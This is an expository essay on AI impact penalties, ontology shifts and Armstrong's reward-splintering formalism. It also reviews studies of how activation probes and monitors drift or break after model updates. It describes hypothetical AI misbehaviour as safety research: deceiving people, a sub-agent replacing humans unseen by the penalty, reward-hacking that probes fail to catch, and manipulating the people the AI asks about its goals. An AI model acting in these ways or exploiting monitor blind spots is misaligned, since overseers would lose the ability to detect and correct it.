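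Four of the five separate scores depend on the hidden states, so an ontology shift could corrupt the scores for truth, impact, the task and the off switch together. The bound helps little in that case, because it grows with the largest error on any history. The fifth score, for waiting, depends only on which action the agent takes, and it has the greatest weight. If the gap between the weights is wide enough, an agent whose other scores had failed would still wait for approval. But the person approving the action relies partly on the agent's messages, and the agent would judge the truth of those messages using the same corrupted states.

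### Whether anyone can preserve the happiness of ghosts

Wentworth objected to the idea of preserving what people can attain. The objection used the example of people who care about ghosts, which exist only in those people's models of the world. Wentworth saw two ways to define the attainable happiness of ghosts, and both fail.

An AI could preserve people's expectations, in which case their attainable utility is high whenever they can do something that will convince them the ghosts are happy. This rewards deception, because exposing a fraudulent medium would reduce the attainable utility of the medium's clients, while helping the medium with better tricks would protect it. The AI could instead try to preserve the ghosts' actual happiness, but there are no ghosts, so no action would count as preserving it or failing to.

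TurnTrout agreed, and added an example that doesn't involve ghosts. A person is unknowingly about to drive off a cliff, and an AI can see that they would realise it if they thought for a moment longer. Realising it would sharply lower the person's estimate of what they can attain, so an AI preserving that estimate would distract them. He concluded that the definitions weren't good enough to serve as an explicit objective. He argued that the practical method avoids the problem by penalising the AI for behaviour that would catastrophically disempower people. Such an AI wouldn't try to help people get what they want, but it wouldn't prevent them from getting it either.

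The reply to Wentworth is to change what the AI measures. A penalty based on the agent's own abilities doesn't require a definition of a ghost, so it avoids the general problem of pointing at human concepts. But it relies entirely on the agent's abilities being a good proxy for people's, and that assumption failed in the lamp example.

Another commenter, riceissa, thought that an AI without a detailed grasp of human values and concepts would either do nothing or make many mistakes. Matthew Barnett answered that a penalty can tolerate more error than an objective, because optimising a slightly wrong goal might be catastrophic, while slightly wrong auxiliary goals might still penalise large impacts heavily. If Barnett is right, a shift that distorts the objective and the auxiliary goals equally would do more damage through the objective. One reason to be cautious about his claim is that a modest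 refinement cut the penalty about twentyfold in the example of the vase with eight arrangements of broken pieces.

### When ability stops tracking power

Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman accept that preserving attainable utility limits an agent's power and side effects in typical situations, but they argue that this connection breaks in more general ones. On their account, the formula keeps its definition, but the ideas it was meant to capture, "power" and "side effect", have splintered. They add that one could equally say those ideas stay the same and only their correlation with the formula breaks. Either way, someone still has to extend the concept of power to new situations, which is the kind of work an ontology-free measure was supposed to avoid.

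Soon after the 2018 proposal, Armstrong had described an extreme case in a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*. An agent releases a sub-agent to kill everyone and replace them with robots that behave as the people would have. The agent continues to see what it would have seen anyway.

His fuller argument depends on a symmetry. It compares releasing the sub-agent with a second action that has no effect but leads to the same observations. For any goal that treats the two actions differently, there is another goal with their labels swapped. Describing that goal takes a program of almost the same length, so it has almost the same weight. Swapping the labels throughout therefore turns one action's penalty into the other's, and the two penalties are nearly equal even though releasing the sub-agent does almost as much damage as possible.

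The objective can still register effects that the penalty misses. For example, designers could define u_A as the agent's best guess at the number of paperclips in the world, and the sub-agent would then raise it greatly by making paperclips. In that case only the penalty fails, and it does so without any change in the agent's concepts. Armstrong proposed choosing auxiliary goals that register large effects on the world, but he recognised that this was almost the same as his own proposal to track a huge list of variables. It would therefore bring back the problem of missing variables.

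Turner instead proposed an extra check that gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects for u_A compared with doing nothing. Setting up an elaborate deception should include at least one such action. Armstrong replied that careful plans include them too, since taking care not to crush a baby sets back an agent whose objective is about making coffee. Turner answered that many imperfect steps are still better than doing nothing, and that how far this holds was an open question. The check also ties the penalty to the objective, so if an ontology shift distorts u_A, the agent will use the distorted version to judge which of its steps are suspicious.

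In a later review of his post, Turner suggested penalising the agent only for becoming better able to achieve its own objective. This requires no list of other goals and no knowledge of human values. The objective and the penalty would then share one function, but the penalty wouldn't depend on that function being right. Money, computers and freedom from shutdown help with almost any goal, so gaining them would count as impact even under a distorted objective.

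The penalty can miss harm that requires no extra power. The railway AI's objective gives a crash 1.0 and sending both trains straight on 0.9. If the AI did nothing now, it could still cause a crash later, because more trains will arrive and it will still control the switches. Crashing today's trains therefore leaves its ability to score 1.0 almost unchanged. The penalty is close to 0, so the AI chooses the crash at any ordinary penalty weight.

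## Bleggs and rubes: concepts that split when the model is refined

Each of these penalties eventually requires someone to decide what an old concept means in a new model. Armstrong tried to describe that decision mathematically, using an example from Yudkowsky.

A factory handles two kinds of object. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are smooth red cubes that don't glow and contain palladium. A robot that counts red things and a robot that counts smooth things will get the same total until a red furred cube comes down the line.

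### What counts as a refinement

Armstrong's models have three parts, F, E and Q. F is a set of features, such as colour and texture. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to work. Q is a probability distribution over E, which lets the agent predict some features from others. In the factory's first model, E contains only ordinary bleggs and rubes, and Q predicts that an object is red if and only if it is smooth.

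A refined model has its own features, environments and probabilities, F\*, E\* and Q\*. A map q takes each environment in a subset E\*₀ of E\* to an old environment, and every old environment must have at least one counterpart in E\*₀. Often q discards the new features. For instance, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike, while the van der Waals equation allows for the space that each gas's molecules take up. A litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure in the old model corresponds to a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on in the refined one, and q maps them all back to the litre of gas.

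The new model must also predict the old environments at least as well as the old model did. *Technical model refinement formalism*, a companion to Armstrong's main essay, says only that "at least as good" means some mix of accuracy and simplicity.

Like de Blanc's φ, the map q runs from the new model to the old one. But φ gave every new cell of the corridor a score, whereas q covers only the environments in E\*₀. A red furred cube has no counterpart in the old factory model, so q does not determine its value.

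### Many rewards that agree on everything so far

Armstrong calls a reward function on the new model a refactoring of the old one if the two agree wherever q applies:

u\*(e\*) = u(q(e\*)) for every e\* in E\*₀

Suppose u counts red objects, and the refined model records colour, texture, shape and glow. Counting red things is a refactoring of u, and so is counting smooth things, cubes or things that don't glow. Any weighted sum of these four counts is also a refactoring if the weights add up to 1. One of Armstrong's examples gives 1 point for being a cube, 0.5 for being smooth and 0.5 for not glowing, and subtracts 1 for being red. It scores every rube at 1 and every blegg at 0, even though it subtracts a point for the colour that u counts.

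This mistake can stay harmless for a long time. If the robot can see only that an object is red, it uses Q to infer that the object is probably a smooth, dark cube, and scores it at 1. The mistake matters only when these features don't occur together. For example, a red, furred, glowing egg would score −1.

To narrow the choice, Armstrong looks for natural refactorings, such as one in which a count of red things remains a count of red things. A refinement splinters the reward unless it leaves exactly one natural refactoring. Extra detail doesn't always splinter the reward. For example, if some rubes turn out to be reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple, the robot can count reddish-purple as red, and all the sensible refactorings still agree.

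The order in which an agent learns things can also matter. Suppose every red object in the training room was a cube and every blue one was an egg, but colour and shape vary independently in the rest of the factory. A robot that records only colour has just one interpretation of "count red things" when it enters the wider factory. If it starts to record shape there, it can go on counting red things. But if it starts to record shape while still in the training room, "count cubes" fits the evidence equally well, and the reward splinters once the robot leaves. Armstrong therefore advises comparing each new model directly with the one from training. An agent that compares each model only with the previous one may translate the reward smoothly several times and never detect that the original instruction was ambiguous.

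### An objective that counts red and a penalty that counts smooth

Armstrong's definitions apply to an impact penalty as well as to an objective. (The production figures and other calculations from here on come from no published source, except where the text names one.) Suppose the robot makes rubes, and its objective u is the number of red things it makes. The owner wants about ten, because a hundred would block the fire exits. The designers set R to the square of the change in the number of red things, compared with a baseline in which the robot does nothing. With μ at 0.05, making n rubes scores

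U = n − 0.05n²

The best choice is ten rubes, which score 5. A hundred would score −400.

The robot can make at most 100 objects a day. It then learns how to make red furred cubes, and someone has to extend the concept "red thing" in both the objective and the impact penalty.

| Objective counts | Penalty counts | What the robot makes | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | Red things | Ten red things of either kind | 5 |
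| Smooth things | Smooth things | Ten rubes | 5 |
| Smooth things | Red things | Ten rubes | 5 |
| Red things | Smooth things | 100 red furred cubes | 100 |

In the last line, the red furred cubes earn 100 points and incur no penalty. Raising μ doesn't help, because R is zero. The third line is safe only because the robot can't make smooth blue eggs; if it could, it would make 100 of them.

Each term in the last line is a faithful refactoring of the original, so a designer who inspected either one alone would find no error. The mismatch could easily arise from the order of learning. The designers might have carried the objective over while the robot recorded only colour, then rederived the penalty from the training examples after the robot gained a sense of touch. If each term were based on one of the four features at random, the two would match only a quarter of the time.

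The cracked crockery example seemed to support the opposite policy of translating the two terms separately, because the crockery would be safe if either translation protected it. In the factory, the objective rewards the same quantity that the penalty limits, so the penalty works only if both terms are translated to the same new concept. Designers would therefore want a shared translation for a quantity that the penalty limits and separate translations for anything that both terms protect. In a real system, a single feature could be both limited and protected, and then neither policy would be safe in every case.

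### Measuring how far a reward has splintered

Armstrong proposed that an AI should detect splintering and respond to it. His measure starts with a list of candidate rewards r. Each has a weight f(r), which is larger if r fits the labelled training examples closely and is simple to describe. Write m(r) for the highest expected score that the AI could get on r if it pursued nothing else. The degree of splintering is then

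Σ f(r) m(r) − m( Σ f(r) r )

The first part adds up what the AI could achieve on each candidate separately. The second is the most it could achieve on their weighted sum with a single plan. The difference is zero if one plan is best for every candidate, and it grows as the candidates conflict more. If the difference exceeds some threshold, the AI treats its reward as splintered.

This measure would miss the danger if the designers applied it to each term of the factory's score separately. Making 100 rubes is best whether the objective counts red things or smooth things, and doing nothing is best whichever of the two the penalty counts, so the result is 0 for both terms. The conflict appears only when the designers apply the measure to the four possible combined scores. With equal weights, the separate maximums of 5, 5, 5 and 100 average 28.75. The best single plan is to make ten rubes, which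 averages 5, so the degree of splintering is 23.75. An alarm based on the objective alone would not have gone off while the robot filled the factory with red furred cubes.

### Asking people

Once the AI detects a split, it can ask people what they meant. A single answer about whether a red furred cube counts as a rube could clarify both the objective and the impact penalty, if the designers apply it to both.

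A robot can need far fewer labels if it chooses the right object to ask about. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which introduced a way to train several classifiers that fit the same data differently, gives a formula for how many randomly chosen labels are enough to pick the best one. If there are two classifiers and one is always right, 95 per cent confidence takes 36 labels when they disagree about half of all objects, and about 88,000 when they disagree about one in a hundred. A robot that shows its owner one red furred cube needs only one label, but it must already know that colour and texture can vary separately.

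People may not know the answer either. Armstrong distinguishes an AI that misunderstands a clear preference from a person whose preference was never settled. More feedback can fix only the first problem. As an example, he imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase honour. The concept has since split into reputation, chastity, personal integrity and vengeance, among others, though people in honour cultures would have felt it was a single concept.

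A more capable AI might also predict how people would answer each version of a question. If different wordings would lead them to endorse different rewards, the AI comes close to choosing its own reward and getting people to approve it. Armstrong suggests giving it examples of manipulative and honest questions. But "manipulative" is also a concept that the AI must extend to new situations, and he accepts that such advice eventually stops working.

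### Acting cautiously

The alternative is to act conservatively when a reward splinters, and very conservatively when it splinters a lot. In the factory, the robot could do this by assuming the lowest candidate value for the objective and the highest for the penalty. Red furred cubes would then earn no reward and still incur a penalty, so the robot would make ten rubes.

Milder forms of caution can still let the robot make more than the owner wanted. Suppose the objective counts red things, and the penalty averages the numbers of red things, smooth things, cubes and things that don't glow. A red furred cube that doesn't glow has three of these four features, so the penalty counts it as three quarters of a rube. The robot would make about 18 of them, far fewer than 100 but nearly twice what the owner wanted.

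On AXRP, Armstrong suggested adding the logarithms of the candidate values, so that a plan can't do well by neglecting one of them completely. He called conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method" and said it doesn't really work for strictly opposed values. Filan, the interviewer, had described a preference for a high bank balance that might reverse once the Bitcoin blockchain reached a certain length. Armstrong proposed ignoring sudden reversals unless something in the person's behaviour pointed to one.

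Armstrong also proposed a term that resembles an impact penalty. An AI trained to make people happy might replace them with cheerful robots, because nothing in its training distinguished people from robots. To discourage this, the reward could include log Q(e), which falls as a situation becomes less probable under the old model. The first factory model gives red furred cubes a probability of zero, so this term would rule them out. But if the date is a feature, the term would also rule out every day after training, because those dates are unprecedented. To avoid this, designers would have to list the features that may change, and Armstrong warns that each one they add gives the AI more ways to go wrong.

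This term depends on the old model's probabilities, so the designers need to keep a copy of that model. The term also penalises anything unfamiliar, whether or not it is harmful. On side effects, Armstrong thinks an AI can't treat sushi and vases correctly without some idea of what they mean to people. He hoped the AI could learn this from examples, since people often eat sushi but seldom want vases smashed.

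### Whether the detector fails with everything else

Detection would give the designers a third safeguard if it worked independently. Holtman, who had pressed Armstrong on the difference between strange inputs and changed concepts, pointed out that machine learning already has many ways to measure uncertainty. He thought they were very good at preventing many kinds of failure, but said that anyone who expected them to catch every bad situation would be disappointed. Armstrong replied that he wanted to automate how an AI deals with such situations. Detection would be one part of this, he said, and it was a matter of degree.

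Treating detection as a matter of degree helps when the AI's candidates disagree a little, but not when the right candidate is missing. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes this problem in classifiers that request labels where they are least certain. If a classifier has learned a spurious correlation, its uncertainty estimates reflect that correlation too, so it can be highly confident about cases it gets wrong. A robot that has learned to recognise rubes by colour alone will confidently classify a red furred cube as a rube, so it won't request a label.

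The earlier invented odds show how much this dependence could matter. The objective and the penalty both failed with probability 0.0595, and ontology shifts accounted for 0.05 of that. A detector that stopped 90 per cent of joint failures, whatever their cause, would reduce the total to about 0.006. A detector that read the same world model might stop 90 per cent of the ordinary joint failures but only 30 per cent of those caused by a shift, which would leave the total at about 0.036, six times as high.

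Misleading descriptions can prevent detection even in a capable system. In 2026, Armstrong tested Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 with a variation on an old story. In the original, Plato defines a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, Diogenes grips a small pale fellow by the neck and argues that he is too stupid to be human. The model recognised the allusion and even recommended using a chicken instead, but it didn't identify the small pale fellow as a possible chicken. This was one informal trial, but it fits Armstrong's argument that the choice of features can determine the verdict before careful reasoning begins.

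A detector could be more independent if it used something other than the robot's learned features, such as a separate camera system or a person who walks the factory floor. These would add the most protection where they could detect differences that the robot's model omits.

### What makes an extension natural

Armstrong's definition of splintering relies on the word "natural", and *Technical model refinement formalism* defines a natural refactoring only as one with "some naturalness or simplicity properties". The definition needs this restriction because "Count red things, except the one in the corner" is also a refactoring. If every refactoring counted, one more ordinary rube would splinter the reward. A cautious robot that considered all such exceptions would never have a reason to make anything.

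However, simplicity depends on the features a model starts with. Suppose one robot records each object's colour and whether the texture is the usual one for that colour. It needs one feature to count red things and two to count smooth things. A second robot records texture and whether the colour is the usual one for that texture, so counting smooth things is simpler for it. The two robots make identical predictions, yet a rule that favours the simplest refactoring gives them different objectives. This is the "grue" problem, and an ontology shift makes it pressing by changing which features the model starts with.

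Sometimes the unnatural extension of a concept is the right one. A commenter on Armstrong's essay imagined a manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two alone, even though the rule "sort every rube and blegg except these" looks arbitrary. The exception makes sense only if the robot's model includes visitors and display cases.

Armstrong offered a partial answer on AXRP, based on experience with image classifiers. Suppose an AI is trained on pictures of either two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also work as a feature. If the AI later sees unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, the useful split is between top and bottom. If it sees pictures in which the left and right halves of digits have been swapped, a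 different split is useful. The features worth separating are the ones that no longer occur together in new data.

This gives "natural" some empirical content, though it requires data in which the features no longer always occur together. It also doesn't determine which of those features people care about. Armstrong said that he could express any ontology change in his formalism, but that this might make it too general. In slides for a talk on the formalism, he listed "easy universality" among its weaknesses. It was relatively easy to construct toy examples in which extending a concept succeeds and others in which it fails. Because the theory allows both outcomes, it can't be used to predict which one a real AI will produce, and Armstrong thought the question was more experimental than theoretical.

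### Smiling faces and misplaced coins

The experiments so far test objectives without impact penalties. Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked on extending concepts, released a set of face images with words printed on them. In the labelled images, every smiling face has "HAPPY" on it and every other face has "SAD". The unlabelled images also include mismatches, such as a smiling face with "SAD" on it. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, so that a person can choose between them.

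An algorithm is better if it needs fewer mismatches. When 10 per cent of the unlabelled images were mismatched, Aligned AI's method scored 0.925, on a scale where mostly random behaviour can reach 0.75. The task is easier than the factory's in one respect, because its designers decided in advance that there were exactly two features to find.

Aligned AI then moved from pictures to an agent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had studied CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end tends to miss the coin and run to the end when the coin is somewhere else. This failure became less likely when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Adding such levels is a good remedy if the designers know beforehand which two features might separate.

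Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested an algorithm that gets no rewards in the new levels. The agent first explored 50 of these levels, and the algorithm compared the situations it encountered with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. This produced two candidate goals, which amounted to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand side. One version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For another, a person could choose the correct goal after seeing an image typical of each. That agent then trained in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

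| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the goal a person chose | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than one that always moved right. In one level, it kept jumping against the far wall with the coin in view behind it, while the agent that pursued the chosen goal turned back for the coin. An agent that got one answer from a person did about six percentage points better than one that relied on caution alone.

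The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of extending the goal correctly, because the last agent practised in the new levels and the standard agent didn't. Armstrong and colleagues also didn't include an agent trained on those levels with the true reward, so it is hard to tell how many of the remaining failures came from difficult levels. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check. The result does show that an agent can find a workable second interpretation of its goal without new rewards, at least when two interpretations are enough.

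Language models did worse on a similar test of human values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gave nine widely used models examples of a user's choices in which a moral value always accompanied a superficial feature. For instance, the user might always choose a formally worded option that avoids harm over an informally worded one that promotes justice. The test then swapped the language styles and asked the models which option the user would choose. On average, the models followed the moral value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the deeper value helped, but they still scored below chance.

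The instructions allowed only "Option A" or "Option B" as an answer, so the test measured how models extend an ambiguous preference when they can't say that it is ambiguous. It still gives a rough idea of how often an objective and a penalty might diverge. If a model inferred each from a separate set of such examples, each inference might independently follow the deeper value with probability 0.3. Both would then follow the deeper value 9 per cent of the time and the superficial feature 49 per cent of the time. In the other 42 per cent, they would follow different features, like the robot that counts red things and penalises smooth ones. In practice, the two inferences would probably be correlated, making a mismatch rarer and a shared error more common.

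### One repair for both terms

Armstrong and Gorman argued that "power" and "side effect" splinter in unusual situations. They also argued that if changes of concept undermine almost every approach to AI safety, a reliable method for extending concepts would help almost all of them. An AI could use the same method to work out what its objective means in a new model and what counts as a side effect there.

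A shared method would also keep the two terms aligned, which would have prevented the factory's problem with the red furred cubes. But if the method failed, both terms would fail together. In the earlier example, suppose that one method repairs both terms in half of all shifts and neither in the other half. The probability that both terms fail is then 0.0345. Two independent methods, each repairing one term half the time, would reduce it to 0.022. The independent methods look better only because this calculation counts each term as either working or broken, and leaves out cases where both translations are reasonable but incompatible with each other.

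The method doesn't yet exist in a general form. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) proposes a new research programme or company to develop it, starting with an AI that recognises when a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to its values. Armstrong expects success to make AI systems more capable too, because an agent that can extend the concepts in its goals can also extend other concepts. If he is right, the method would give the agent more reason to refine its model, and its objective and impact penalty would need translating more often.

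## Trained networks: rewards and penalties read from learned features

A neural network's closest equivalent to an ontology is its learned internal representation, the activations (long lists of numbers) that it computes between input and output. It has no list of cells, atoms or red cubes for designers to translate. Training determines what the activations represent, and further training can change that. Researchers can therefore measure how often a reward or penalty fitted to one version of a representation still works on the next, which the worked examples had to assume.

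### A reward from the game and a penalty from pictures

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved the attainable utility penalty from small gridworlds to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earned reward for making grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Green cells did not affect the reward, but the researchers wanted the agent to leave them alone. The agent could disturb some patterns by walking up to them.

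The penalty required an auxiliary reward, and drawing a random reward for every state was impractical. The researchers instead derived one from pictures of the screen, which they collected while the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. They used the pictures to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture and then tries to reconstruct it. This autoencoder compressed each picture to a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. Next, they trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action. They then froze that network and trained the agent for 3.9 million steps on the game's reward minus the penalty.

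They measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares the penalised agent with one trained with the same algorithm on the game's reward alone.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Make grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
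| Make grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

Turner and colleagues also tried penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. This protected the green cells better in two of the tasks, but the agent earned less reward, and where yellow cells kept appearing, it usually earned none.

According to an appendix, the auxiliary reward used shrunken images of the screen, while all other learning used the game's internal state. The objective therefore came from the game and the penalty from a frozen network. Neither depended on the agent's own network, which changed throughout training, so a change in the agent's representation could not have corrupted either one. Designers can choose whether a goal and a penalty share an ontology.

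Once the penalty is frozen, its network can't learn about things that were missing from its training pictures. The experiment doesn't show how serious this is, because the researchers trained the autoencoder on levels with and without yellow cells, even though agents in the yellow-cell task first practised without them. When the agent had to handle more levels, side effects tended to increase and task reward fell. The researchers suspected that a single number couldn't encode so many levels.

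### Frozen copies and changing networks

Later systems also tend to separate the reward from the penalty. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a language-model agent scores its own candidate actions, and separate overseers, such as smaller models, supply the penalty. The method raises the penalty's weight after each observed failure, which could correct a penalty that had become too small but not one that is zero for the harmful action.

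The training runs in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) come closer to the formula u − μR. A language model learned to solve number puzzles and could cheat by reading a file. It received a task reward and a penalty, weighted at 0.4, from a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. The researchers refitted the probe every ten updates and measured how far its direction had moved. The model's average activation stayed close to where it began (cosine similarity 0.91 to 0.97), but the probe's direction moved much further. A designer who checked only the average would have thought the representation was stable.

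In these runs, the penalty also shrank to zero whenever all attempts in a group earned the same task reward. If a change of concepts made the objective give every attempt the same score, the penalty would also fall to zero. The two terms could then fail together even though only the penalty depended on learned features.

Drift can weaken a probe without any sign in the model's behaviour. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the share of cheating that a probe could detect fell from 89 to 48 per cent during a training run in which the model never cheated.

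One remedy is to read the term from a frozen copy of the original model. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried this with a learned bonus added to a language model's reward. Over 1,000 training steps, the bonus had a variance of 0.002 with the frozen copy and 0.087 with the changing model. The frozen version also produced a slightly better model, although this is a single comparison on one model. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) instead tested reward models, which learn to score answers as people would, with a term that held their representations close to the original. The model whose representation moved least was not the best, because very strong anchoring restricted what it could learn.

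### How often an update breaks a probe

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, updated the models, and tested the same probes on the updated versions. The four kinds of probe detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop.

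Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, caused big drops in about 2 per cent of tests. Fine-tuning caused them in 43 to 54 per cent, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan considered unusable. The personal-information probes were the most fragile, with big drops in 57 per cent of all tests, compared with 8 per cent for the refusal probes.

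These are failure rates for single probes, but they also reveal something about joint failure. Duan tested every kind of probe after the same updates and at the same layers, so the personal-information and harmfulness probes form 630 matched pairs. The personal-information probe had a big drop in 360 pairs and the harmfulness probe in 226. If the drops were independent, both probes would have dropped in about 129 pairs. But quantization caused at most 16 of these drops, so at least 570 of them occurred in the 420 pairs from fine-tuned models. Both probes must therefore have dropped in at least 150 pairs. (Duan doesn't report this bound, but it follows from the published totals.)

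Fine-tuning was a common cause of the drops in the probes' scores, and testing the probes only after quantization would not have revealed this. But a probe is often usable even after a big drop, since one that falls from 0.95 to 0.90 still ranks most examples correctly.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports better results for probes that detect unsafe requests. Tsatsos trained the probes on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction that separated safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, and training on the stronger model's reasoning rotated most of them by similar amounts. An update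 of this kind would probably also rotate the directions that an objective and a penalty are read from, though both might keep working.

The choice of test may explain part of the difference. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests with similar wording. Duan used the same set for the refusal probes, which were the most stable of the four kinds. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports clear losses on XSTest after fine-tuning models to refuse harmful requests. Describing each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples substantially reduced those losses.

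AUC also ignores the size of R, which affects the combined score u − μR, because it depends only on how a probe ranks examples. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models, and 38 to 68 per cent on the models trained on a stronger model's reasoning. A penalty based on such a probe would have become stricter even with μ unchanged. A change in the other direction would be more dangerous. In the cup-fetching example, the robot takes the detour if μ is at least 0.03. If μ were 0.05 and an update halved every value of R, the robot would start smashing vases, even though R still ranked the routes correctly.

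### One map for every probe

A probe can fail even though the model still represents the concept. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance. Duan then repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of a model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, where a repair meant recovering at least half the lost AUC or raising the AUC above 0.70.

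This map does the same job as de Blanc's φ. Duan fitted one map for each updated layer and used it for every probe on that layer. If an objective and a penalty both depended on the same layer, they could share its map and any errors in it.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found the same kind of drift in models that were still training. The performance of old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a map fitted without labels restored it in all nine cases. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a model to move its activations towards a reconstruction of them. This erased information that even newly trained probes couldn't recover, so no map could have repaired an old probe.

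The successful repairs suggest that ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes how a network encodes its concepts while leaving the concepts intact. If a simple map can recover the old concept, the concept hasn't splintered. These experiments are therefore a weak proxy for shifts that refine or replace concepts. Dingeto's case, in which information is erased, is closer to replacing a concept.

Maps can even connect models from different companies. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) used 600 neutral sentences to fit rotations between six models from four families, then transferred probes across all 30 ordered pairs. On three tests that depended only on the prompt, such as whether a request was safe, the probes kept 94 to 99.5 per cent of their advantage over chance. A probe for sycophancy (a model changing its answer to match the user's opinion) did much worse, with its AUC falling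 from 0.82 to 0.62. This was partly because different prompts made different models sycophantic.

A penalty based on attainable utility may be more like the sycophancy probe. A harmful request stays harmful when a new model reads it, but a new agent may be able to do things the old one couldn't. If so, the penalty would need new measurements of the agent's abilities as well as a good map.

Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible maps, which matched the two models' activations on ordinary sentences more closely but transferred the probes less well because they distorted the directions the probes used. De Blanc's method could go wrong in a similar way, since it chooses φ only by how well the two models fit. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved from a small model to a larger one worked reasonably well on most datasets, but those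 for code and language needed retraining.

### Answers and probes that change together

A probe can also fail within a single conversation, without any change in the model's weights. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each paired with both possible answers, and trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. When they told the model it was "opposite day", the probe's readings reversed, so they added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data to make it more robust.

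They then replayed two scripted conversations as though the model had taken part in them. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model discussed the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but its readings reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, so that false answers looked more factual than true ones.

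The model's own accuracy fell on the same topics:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

If an agent's objective relied on the model's answers and its penalty relied on the probe, both would be wrong about chakras after the chakras conversation, but testing them on general science questions would reveal few errors in either. Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to showing an objective and a penalty failing together.

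The reversal may not involve any new concepts, though. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role. When it argued both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the probe's readings switched whenever it changed sides. They barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. The researchers tested only a few conversations and did not establish what caused the reversal. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and small in a 4-billion-parameter one, so it may increase with model size.

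### Judges that make the same mistakes

Designers who want to avoid a shared representation could have one model judge whether the task succeeded and another judge the side effects. This would help to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different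 companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time on questions with ten options, the expected agreement is about 81 per cent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent of the questions, κ is about 0.47. Goel and colleagues also took the models' confidence into account. They found that, among 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

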